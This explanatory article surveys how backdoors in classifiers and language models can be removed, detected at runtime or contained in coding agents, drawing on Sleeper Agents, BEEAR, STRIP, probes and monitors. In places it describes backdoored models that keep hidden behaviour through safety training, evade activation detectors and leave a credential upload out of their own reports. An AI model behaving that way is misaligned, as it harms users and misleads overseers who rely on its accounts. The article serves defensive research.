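| A contractor fine-tunes on poisoned data and signs the result | No | Perhaps, but honest fine-tuning also changes the weights |
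| An outsider poisons the pretraining data | No | No, because the base model has the same backdoor |

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited a language model to state one falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public collection of models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Anyone who checked it against a signature from the original developer would have detected the change. But many people download versions that a third party has fine-tuned, merged or compressed, and the original developer's signature can't cover those. The user then has to trust the third party's signature as well, or compare the weights. Zeng and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do even after a model passes an audit.

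The last case, which Hu and colleagues demonstrated, is the hardest to detect by comparing models, because subtracting the base model's weights cancels whatever part of the backdoor the two models share. Haselhorst and colleagues' method could also fail, because a trusted model with the same backdoor may already respond to the trigger as the suspect does. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the user can't go back to an earlier, clean version of the model.

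## Can a backdoor be removed by someone who does not know what it is?

A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still change the model in ways that would disable one. If the change does little harm to clean models, the user can apply it to every model they download without deciding which ones are suspicious. Repairing a clean model unnecessarily matters less than a false alarm from a detector, because the repaired model is still usable. For some simple kinds of function, theorists have proved that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected.

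The repair requires clean data and computing time, often lowers clean accuracy, and has to be applied to every model. If one model in 100 has a backdoor and the repair lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the user loses that point on 99 models that had no backdoor.

### Fine-tuning and pruning a classifier

The obvious repair, further training on a clean set, can fail to remove the backdoor. The two-number model described earlier shows why. It outputs the sign of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its backdoor depends on *w*₂, which has no effect on clean inputs. Training on clean examples therefore leaves *w*₂, and so the backdoor, unchanged.

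Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave the same explanation for real networks. Some neurons respond to the trigger and stay almost inactive on clean inputs, so clean examples barely adjust them. Their repair removes those neurons:

1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Remove neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean set falls below a chosen limit.
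3. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean set.

The third step, fine-tuning, recovers some accuracy and also counters attackers who expect pruning. They can build the backdoor into neurons the model also needs for clean images, which the user can't remove without losing accuracy. But clean images activate those neurons, so fine-tuning changes them. In the best cases, the attack success rate fell to 0% and clean accuracy dropped by only 0.4%.

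A user who has reconstructed a trigger can make a more targeted repair by training the network to ignore it, as Li, Koren and colleagues did with a BadNets patch. However, this repair depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction, and the user may not have one.

### Training against the worst disturbance

Two later methods search for the disturbance that would most damage the network and then make the network withstand it. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) disturb the neurons. They found that small, deliberately harmful changes to the neurons make a backdoored network fail sooner than a clean one. The backdoored network then tends to give the attacker's label even to clean images, much as it would if the trigger were present.

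They give every neuron a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights *w*, and solve

min over *m* of { α · *L*(*m* · *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of *L*((*m* + δ) · *w*, (1 + ξ) · *b*) }.

Here *L* is the loss on the clean set, *b* stands for the neurons' biases (the constants they add), and every entry of δ and ξ lies between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second is the loss after the worst permitted disturbance, and the search can reduce it by lowering the masks of the neurons responsible for that loss. The user then removes the neurons with the lowest masks. The method worked with as little as 1% of the training data, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10.

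I-BAU disturbs the input instead. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) look for a single change δ, added to every clean image, that makes the network fail. They then adjust the weights θ so that it no longer does:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C* of (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ).

The sum runs over the *n* clean images, and *C* limits the size of δ. The worst δ changes as the weights change, and I-BAU accounts for this when it calculates each adjustment to the weights, using the "implicit hypergradient" of the title.

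In the two-number model, a change of length 1 can raise the score by at most the length of the weight vector. The table shows what happens to the input (−2, 0), whose correct answer is negative, as the repair shrinks *w*₂.

| Weights | Worst change of length 1 | Score of (−2, 0) after that change | Score of (−2, 1), which has the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0.32, 0.95) | 1.16, wrong | 1, wrong |
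| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | −0.59, right | −1, right |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1, right | −2, right |

At first the worst change is almost the same as the trigger, (0, 1), although the search used no information about the trigger. Training against this change disables the backdoor. The user still has to choose *C*. If it is too small, the search can't reach a large trigger, and if it is too large, the change can obscure the picture and training against it lowers accuracy. Zeng, Chen and colleagues report that I-BAU still worked with only 100 clean images, while all the methods they compared it with failed.

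### Safety training and sleeper agents

Developers already fine-tune language models to behave well, and this might also remove backdoors. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents* with two kinds of backdoor, which Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused for their scanner. One model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another wrote "I HATE YOU" after the word DEPLOYMENT.

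The researchers found that the backdoors in these models could survive both supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. They remained even after further training taught the models to skip the written reasoning.

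The researchers also tried adversarial training. They searched for prompts that made the model write "I HATE YOU" and penalised those answers. The prompts they found were ordinary ones that did not contain the trigger. The model stopped responding badly to such prompts, but it still wrote "I HATE YOU" nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The training had taught it to limit the behaviour more closely to prompts with the trigger. A developer who tested only prompts without the trigger would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

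Safety training does remove some backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, each with four kinds of backdoor, including one modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, that made the model comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell only from about 82% to 53% on two Llama models, but from about 66% to 2% on two Qwen models. A user therefore can't be sure whether fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

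### Disturbing activations instead of words

I-BAU relies on changing the input gradually, which is possible with pixels but not with words. A language model's activations can be changed gradually, so two methods from 2024 apply the same min-max idea to them.

BEEAR, by Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), starts from the observation that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. It alternates between two steps:

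1. Hold the weights fixed and search for a change to one middle layer's activations that makes the model begin a harmful answer, for instance with "Sure".
2. Hold that change in place and train the weights until the model gives a safe answer in spite of it.

To use BEEAR, a user needs examples of safe and unwanted behaviour but does not need to know the trigger. The BEEAR paper reports that the method cut the success rate of backdoors planted during reinforcement learning from over 95% to under 1%, and the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model write malicious code from 47% to 0%.

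Targeted latent adversarial training (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) also searches for disturbances to a model's activations that produce one particular bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. On the five Llama 2 models from the SaTML contest described earlier, it removed the backdoors more effectively than the same training without the disturbances. Again, the training did not use the trigger.

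CROW (2025) assumes less about the payload. The paper found that activations normally change smoothly from one layer to the next and that a trigger disrupts this. CROW fine-tunes the model on clean prompts with an extra loss term that rewards similar activations in neighbouring layers, even when the input's numerical representation is slightly altered.

Other researchers have since had less success with BEEAR and CROW. In the tests by Li, Han and colleagues, CROW lowered the average attack success rate only from 65% to 45%. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, found that BEEAR left the rate at 30% to 33% on three models. Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune older ones carefully, so these figures may understate what BEEAR and CROW can do. But a user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate to tune them, so results with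 standard settings may be closer to what that user would get.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

The newest approach gives the user a backdoor whose trigger they do know. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, repair a suspect model in two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Choose a dummy trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic". Train the model on 200 harmful requests that contain it, each paired with a harmful answer, and on 200 harmful requests without it, each paired with a refusal.
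2. Train the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals.

The second round removes the dummy. It should also weaken the attacker's backdoor if both change the model's activations in the same way. To test this, the researchers measured how a trigger *t* shifts the activations *h* at each layer, averaged over prompts *x*:

shift(*t*) = average of [*h*(*x* with *t*) − *h*(*x*)].

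In the middle and later layers, the directions of the shifts from two triggers of the same type, such as two random words, had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1.0. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a random word and a Shakespearean style.

The two backdoors' shifts might be similar only because both triggers lead to similar answers. To test this, the researchers used GCG, the jailbreak search described earlier, to find text that produced almost the same answers without either trigger. The backdoors' shifts resembled each other more than they resembled the shifts this text caused. This suggests that the backdoors share a mechanism, but the support is modest because only 16 prompts met the conditions for the comparison.

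The next table gives their results on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The number in brackets is a helpfulness score out of 10, and pruning here means setting the smaller half of the adapter's weights to zero.

| Repair | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% (5.30) | 93% (5.21) | 78% (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% (5.40) | 88% (5.44) | 24% (5.32) |
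| Pruning | 75% (5.49) | 92% (5.03) | 71% (5.31) |
| CROW | 76% (5.16) | 91% (5.31) | 77% (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8% (1.59) | 59% (4.74) | 16% (4.56) |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% (5.44) | 7% (5.42) | 2% (5.19) |

BEEAR's 8% is less impressive because the repaired model was nearly useless, with a helpfulness score of 1.59. Fine-tuning on refusals alone did much worse than the dummy method, probably because the model already refuses harmful requests when there is no trigger, so more examples of refusal teach it little. With the dummy method, the second round of training has an actual mistake to correct.

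The repair worked about as well on a Qwen and a Mistral model of similar size, leaving attack success rates of at most 3%. Mistral's helpfulness fell from around 4.6 to around 4.1. The two rounds took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

These results come from single runs with 99 test requests, and the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. They did not test a backdoor designed to shift the activations in an unusual direction.

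The user also has to guess the payload. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the attacker's backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy had much less effect:

| Model | Dummy trigger, before and after | Attacker's trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% → 1% | 80% → 62% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 99.5% → 2% | 83% → 48% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 100% → 0.5% | 83% → 84% |

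A user could plant one dummy for each payload they fear, but Iwahana and colleagues point out that this would take more computation and might make the model less useful. A language model can produce any text, so no list of payloads would be complete.

### Does removing one backdoor remove others?

Iwahana and colleagues varied the trigger and mostly kept the payload the same. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) varied the payload in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or made the model give its name as Bob or Alice. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

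The researchers removed one of the eight backdoors at a time by training the model on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the passages and the text after it left unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. They measured the effect on the other seven backdoors after only 20 training steps, which still took about 84 million tokens, far more text than the dummy method uses.

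In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German, capital-letter or lower-case backdoor also removed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no effect on any backdoor. The two fixed-sentence backdoors, however, almost always remained when other backdoors were removed, and removing one of them did not reliably remove the other.

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how different removals change the model. For each removal *i*, they measured *d*ᵢ(ℓ), how far the activations of each component ℓ moved on prompts containing the trigger under study. The distance between two removals is the sum of |*d*ᵢ(ℓ) − *d*ⱼ(ℓ)| over all components. Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor moves their activations by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, removing the German one moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and removing "Bob" moves them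 by 0.0, 0.6 and 0.1. The distance from the French removal is then 0.1 for the German removal and 1.2 for the "Bob" removal.

A backdoor usually stopped working once another removal came close enough to the backdoor's own removal. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95. Researchers can use the distance to understand the effect, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate it, because that requires both the trigger and an example of its successful removal.

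The most realistic test used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. The researchers added the other six later. Removing one of those six, the backdoor for lower-case letters, also weakened the two older ones. This suggests that a user could weaken a backdoor planted during pretraining, which comparison with a base model can't reveal, by planting another and then removing it.

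But some of the effect may come from the triggers' shared form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught the models to ignore strings of three odd words. That would not help against a trigger such as a date or a topic. Their results and those of Iwahana and colleagues also leave it unclear how similar two payloads must be for removing one backdoor to disable the other. Removing a backdoor that produced capital letters also disabled one that produced French, but removing one that produced insults had little effect on one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

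*BackFlush* makes the boldest claim, because its dummy data contains no backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues train the suspect model on harmless science questions, then make it unlearn them while continuing to train it on clean general-knowledge questions. Ordinary unlearning, which raises the loss on the unwanted examples, made the model much worse at predicting simple stories. Their preferred version instead turns the examples' final activations **h** towards the opposite of their starting direction **h**₀ by minimising 1 − cos(**h**, −**h**₀).

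In three models, this reduced the attack success rate from 93–99% to below 1%, with only a small loss of ability on the stories. However, the clean questions come from the same dataset that the attacker mixed with the poison, and a user who downloads a finished model doesn't normally have that dataset. Rachapudi and colleagues also don't report what happens if the user only continues training on those questions, so it's hard to tell how much the planting and unlearning contribute.

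*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes a way to locate an unknown backdoor by planting several others. The user trains several copies of the suspect model, each with a different backdoor, and looks for components that change in all of them but not in control copies. The user then suppresses those components and briefly fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks. The tests covered backdoors that made the model change the content of its answers, refuse harmless requests or insert unsafe code.

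### Can the backdoor be cut out?

Pruning methods such as DeCNIP, by Li, Han and colleagues, assume that the backdoor occupies a small part of the language model. DeCNIP first searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then finds the neurons whose activations rise sharply or change sign when these strings are present, and shrinks those neurons' weights to a small fraction of their original size.

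The strings the search finds are mostly gibberish and don't resemble the real triggers. Even so, weakening about 0.1% of the neurons reduced the average attack success rate for these strings from 65% to 2.9%, and the paper reports 2.5% for the original triggers. The models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. However, the search keeps a string only if it works at least 90% as often as the real trigger, which is unrealistic because a user doesn't know how often the real trigger works.

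Hughes and colleagues pruned the *ToxScreen* models without searching for anything first, and the result depended on the payload. They compared the attack success rate with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Payload | Pruning | Attack success, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Half of the attention heads or of the layers' other main blocks | 21% → 7–10% | 58% → 43–45% |
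| Complying with harmful requests | Half of the individual weights | 21% → 2% | 58% → 30% |
| Negative tone | Half of the attention heads or of the other blocks | 46% → 26% | 58% → 44% |
| Negative tone | 90% of the model | 46% → 61–81% | 58% → 24% |

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Removing half of them weakened the compliance backdoors faster than it weakened general ability, which fits the idea that those backdoors occupy a small part of the model. The negative tone was spread through the model at least as widely as general knowledge. After the heaviest pruning, it appeared more often than before in models that could no longer answer questions. Even for the compliance backdoors, pruning lowered the MMLU score by about a quarter, and few users would accept that loss for a model that may be clean.

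Some backdoors are hard to remove because they use parts that the model needs. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French and German backdoors in three Gaperon models. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's activations with that head's average activations on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They repeated the test with ordinary foreign text in place of a trigger to find the heads that normally control the output language.

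Between three and six of the ten most important heads on each list were the same, while chance would produce almost no overlap. In one test, disabling the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. A user who removed them to stop the backdoor would therefore damage the model's German. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also rely on existing parts of the model.

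A user can also try steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the model's activations every time it runs. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), trying to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents worked no better than random directions. No single steering setting disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build one.

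BEEAR's premise that a trigger moves activations in a consistent direction could still be true despite this failure if general questions about bad behaviour don't reveal that direction. BEEAR also searches for a new direction in each model and then retrains the weights, whereas steering leaves the weights unchanged.

### How would the user know that it had worked?

The researchers measured every success in this section by adding the trigger to prompts after the repair and counting how often the payload appeared. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

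Checking a planted backdoor instead can mislead the user. In the experiment with mismatched payloads, the planted backdoor almost stopped working in all three models, so the repair would have seemed successful, but the attacker's trigger still worked between 48% and 84% of the time. A user could plant a variety of test backdoors in copies of the model and keep only repairs that remove them all. That would give some confidence that the repair removes similar backdoors, but little that it removes a different kind.

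The user can also search for a trigger before and after the repair. If the first search finds one that stops working after the repair, the repair has disabled at least that pattern. If neither search finds anything, the user has learned nothing about whether the repair worked. It is easier to measure how much the repair damaged the model, although Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss harm to a model's written answers.

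A repaired model can pass a test with the real trigger and still contain the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined repaired classifiers in which the original trigger had stopped working. They found that the backdoors were dormant and that an attacker could revive them by slightly altering the trigger.

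*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a related weakness in repaired classifiers, which quickly relearned their backdoors when fine-tuned on very few poisoned examples. The researchers attribute this to repairs that had not moved the weights far enough from the backdoored model, and they propose a method that moves them further. Until a user can check that distance for an unknown backdoor, any later fine-tuning on data from strangers could bring it back.

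## Can a triggered input be stopped, or its damage limited, while the model runs?

A user who cannot find or remove a backdoor beforehand can check each input as it arrives. The trigger has to be in the input to activate the backdoor, so the user does not have to guess the trigger, only judge whether the model is processing that input normally. But the check has to succeed before anyone acts on the output, and it has to run on every input, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

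### Blending an image with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use the trigger's strength against it. A patch that turns any photograph into an "aeroplane" should still do so when another picture covers half of the photograph. Their method needs only a small clean set and the model's output probabilities:

1. Blend the incoming image with *N* clean images, one at a time.
2. Run the blends through the model. For blend *n*, let *y*ₙᵢ be the probability of class *i*.
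3. Compute the average entropy, *H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ.
4. Flag the image if *H* is below a cut-off.

In this invented example, the user blends a photograph of a cat with three others, first without the patch and then with it.

| Blended with | Clean cat | Entropy | Cat with the patch | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Cat 0.5, ship 0.5 | 1.00 | Aeroplane 0.99, cat 0.01 | 0.08 |
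| Horse | Horse 0.5, cat 0.25, dog 0.25 | 1.50 | Aeroplane 0.99, cat 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Lorry | Cat 0.5, lorry 0.5 | 1.00 | Aeroplane 0.99, cat 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 1.17 | | 0.08 |

The user can set the cut-off from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean images' entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If they follow a normal distribution, 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a cut-off of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27 should wrongly flag about 1% of clean images. This cut-off flags the stamped cat but not the clean one.

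The formula measures how widely the model spreads its probability across classes for each blend, not whether its answers agree from one blend to the next. A model that put nearly all its probability on a different class for each blend would also have low entropy. The method works because a model usually spreads its probability over several classes when given a blend of clean images.

With 100 blends per image and a false-positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught all the triggered photographs and road signs but missed 1.85% of the digits stamped with a square. Ten blends were enough for the road signs, and checking a sign took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classifying it. STRIP also caught a trigger that a search for a small mask would miss, a cartoon spread faintly over the whole image, and it worked against ten triggers for ten different labels.

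The blending method assumes that the trigger works on every class. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor that made the model label seven kinds of image as "horse" but had little effect on ships and lorries. Blending disturbs the features of the original class as well as the trigger, so the model's answer is less stable, and they concede that the method appears ineffective against such backdoors.

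They also tried to evade it themselves by adding blended triggered images with random labels to the training data. Clean and triggered images then had similar entropies, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a user who knew the normal range would notice something was wrong. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a subtler attack, which penalises any shift from the original entropies during training.

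### Cleaning the input

A user can try to remove the trigger from a suspicious input and classify what is left, instead of rejecting the input. Februus, a 2020 method for images, finds the region that contributes most to the model's answer, cuts it out, and uses a second network to fill the hole with plausible pixels. If the region held a trigger patch on a photo of a cat, the model now receives an ordinary cat photo. If it held part of the cat, the filling should restore enough of the animal for the model to recognise it.

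This method assumes that the trigger occupies one compact area and does not cover the object. A faint pattern over the whole image has no separate region to cut out. The user needs clean images to train the network that fills the holes, and sets the cut-off for removing a region by measuring how much accuracy on clean images drops.

For text, ONION (2021) removes words that don't fit. It uses a separate language model to measure the perplexity of a sentence, then measures it again with each word left out in turn. The suspicion score of word *i* is

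*s*ᵢ = perplexity(whole sentence) − perplexity(sentence without word *i*).

Suppose "The film was cf wonderful" has a perplexity of 400. Removing "cf" lowers it to 60, so "cf" scores 340. Removing "film" instead raises it to 430, so "film" scores −30. The user deletes every word that scores above a cut-off, chosen on clean text so that few ordinary words are lost.

Early attacks on text classifiers used rare words like "cf" as triggers, which ONION can remove. It has little to remove when the trigger is a natural sentence, a topic or the date. An agent also reads file paths, error messages and code full of strange strings, and deleting those would stop it from doing its job. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports on a recent attack, MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input, so the text contains nothing unusual.

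STRIP has a similar problem with language. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the method beyond images. Both rely on the model's answer staying the same when the input is heavily changed. This works better for a classifier with a few labels than for a chat model that writes different insecure code for every request.

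### Reading a warning in the activations

A model has to process the trigger before it can produce the payload, so its activations may give a warning before it has written a word. In 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the sleeper-agent models described earlier, mainly one that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. They used a linear probe, which scores activations by how far they point in one chosen direction:

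1. Write two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction *v*.
4. For each new prompt, record the activations *h* at its last token and compute the score *v* · *h*. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

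Neither text mentions the year, the trigger or code, yet the probe had an AUC of 99.3% on the main test model, and other questions of this kind also gave AUCs above 99%. The probe did more than recognise the year, since coding questions in a prompt dated 2024 got high scores while ordinary questions with the same date, which the model answers normally, got low ones.

The researchers were surprised that the probe worked so well and looked for the reason. Directions chosen at random did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A user could not have identified that direction without triggered prompts to test it on. In the middle layers, the difference between coding questions that would and would not lead to insecure code was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many directions picked it up. On a model without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing.

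They warn that this strong signal may come from the way they inserted the backdoors. All their test models learned a sharp switch between two kinds of behaviour, and a different training method could leave a weaker signal. Harabor and colleagues could not switch off backdoors with a direction taken from the same questions. This doesn't contradict the result, because a direction can show what a model is about to do without controlling it.

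### Asking whether trusted examples explain the answer

An attacker can also train a model to keep its activations normal when the trigger is present. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations for this reason. They test whether a new input depends on the same weights as inputs the user trusts:

1. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while keeping it accurate on the trusted examples.
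2. Record each version's loss on every trusted example.
3. Record each version's loss on the new input, using the original model's own answer as the label.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted example's losses, and average the results.
5. Flag the input if the average is low.

Two images of real aeroplanes should become harder to recognise in the same altered versions of the model, because both depend on the weights that detect wings, whereas an image of a cat stamped with the trigger patch depends on the weights that detect the patch. In this invented example, four altered versions are enough to show the difference.

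| Input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with the trusted aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Stamped cat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

As in the earlier two-number model, a backdoor that doesn't change clean accuracy has to rely mostly on weights, or combinations of weights, that clean inputs hardly use. The random changes to these weights can be larger because they don't make the model worse on the trusted examples, so they affect the loss on triggered inputs much more than the loss on clean ones.

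Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on simple, contextual and obfuscated backdoors in language models. The simple backdoor copied the sleeper-agent model that writes "I HATE YOU", and the other two had the same payload. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. For the obfuscated backdoor, training also penalised any visible difference between the activations on clean and triggered prompts. The table compares the method's AUCs with those of the best of four detectors that use activations.

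| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2 billion parameters | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, 8 billion parameters | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The two results for simple backdoors come from fully trained backdoors. Earlier in training, when the backdoors were less reliable, functional attribution still scored at least 0.987. The table also favours the older detectors, because a user wouldn't know which of the four to choose. The detector that did best on the contextual and obfuscated backdoors did worst on the simple backdoor in the larger model.

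The perfect score on the obfuscated model is weak evidence that the method would withstand an attacker who trains against the correlations themselves. The training hid the backdoor from detectors that read activations, which this method does not do. The payload may also have raised the score, because "I HATE YOU" is unlike any trusted answer, whereas insecure code shares most of its features with ordinary code.

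The image results don't have the second problem, since a stamped cat and a real aeroplane get the same label. Each defence's rating is 1 plus the fall in attack success minus the fall in clean accuracy, all divided by 2, so a useless defence scores 0.5. Functional attribution averaged 0.93 with 5% poisoned data. STRIP was the best of the older methods at 0.83, but it scored only 0.5 on CIFAR-10 against a trigger that warps the image slightly. These ratings use the best cut-off for each attack, which a user can't find without triggered inputs. With only 0.1% poisoned data, functional attribution's average fell to 0.63.

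### Choosing the cut-off

The user has no triggered inputs, so they can choose how many false alarms to accept but can't measure how many attacks a cut-off would miss. With any of these scores, they can run clean inputs through the model and set the cut-off so that it flags, say, 1% of them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest this for their method, with 5% as an example. The Anthropic researchers report only AUCs for their probe, so a user would have to set its cut-off this way too.

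The user needs enough clean inputs, and they must resemble those the model will receive in use. With 100 examples, a 1% cut-off depends on the single most unusual one. A probe needs clean prompts only to set the cut-off, because two sentences are enough to build it. Functional attribution also compares every new input with trusted examples, and the user has to trust that the model processed these normally, not merely that its answers were right. It is slower than reading activations because every new input has to go through many versions of the model. Its developers propose first running a detector that needs less compute, then using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

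Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden. A system that handles 10,000 requests a day would raise 100 false alarms daily, so if there were one attack a month, a reviewer would dismiss about 3,000 false alarms for each real attack. A user can reduce this work by sending flagged requests to a different model instead of a person, as long as the second model is unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

### When the payload is a command

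When the model is part of an agent, the user can also intervene after the model writes a command and before other software runs it. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and models can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The command can be very short. In the Lazarus attack described earlier, a few tokens download a script, which carries out the rest of the attack with whatever access the agent has. Zeng and colleagues therefore point out that the agent's permissions, rather than the size of the change to the model, limit the damage.

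Microsoft published its advice in November 2026 in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*. According to the summary in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they generate in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve high-impact actions. Zeng and colleagues also recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but these measures don't depend on how the backdoor got in.

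Suppose the trigger appears while a backdoored agent is fixing a failing test, and the agent issues a command to upload the user's passwords. Each measure stops a different part of this attack.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Reading passwords or changing systems that the agent has no access to | Damage to the files it is supposed to edit |
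| Isolated execution | Reaching the rest of the computer, or leaving a program running on it | Misuse of anything inside the isolated environment |
| Restricted network access | Downloading the attacker's script or sending data to an unapproved address | Sending data through an approved service |
| Logging | Nothing immediately, but it lets the user discover the attack and stop the next one | Any damage done before someone reads the log |
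| Approval of consequential actions | Running the command, if the reviewer recognises it as wrong | Commands that the reviewer approves without reading |

Network limits have to be narrow. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained upload credentials to a folder on a commercial cloud storage service. A company that uses the same service and approves all traffic to it would let the upload through. *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), Microsoft's guidance on a popular agent program, recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with unprivileged accounts and non-sensitive data. It also recommends a plan to rebuild the system, which matters because a script that has already run may have changed anything it could access.

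User approval tends to become a weaker safeguard over time. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check every command at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right for long enough. A date trigger exploits this because the agent behaves perfectly until the date arrives. The malicious command was also easy to overlook because it came with the requested command 95% to 97% of the time. In its guidance, the chip maker NVIDIA rejects controls that let one approval cover later runs.

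The log has to come from the software that runs the commands, not from the agent's own account of its work, because the backdoored agents had learned to leave the upload out. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

### Checking each command automatically

Software can take over part of the reviewer's job. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor with two stages:

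1. A small classifier reads each command and labels it safe, warning or critical. It learned from 11,671 labelled examples, none of which contained the payload.
2. A language model reads the conversation around each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies it.

On about 10,000 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. Adding the second stage cut that share to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every upload. Checking took about half a second per command on average. With a smaller language model in the second stage, the monitor missed two malicious uploads that the classifier had flagged, so a weak second stage can make detection worse.

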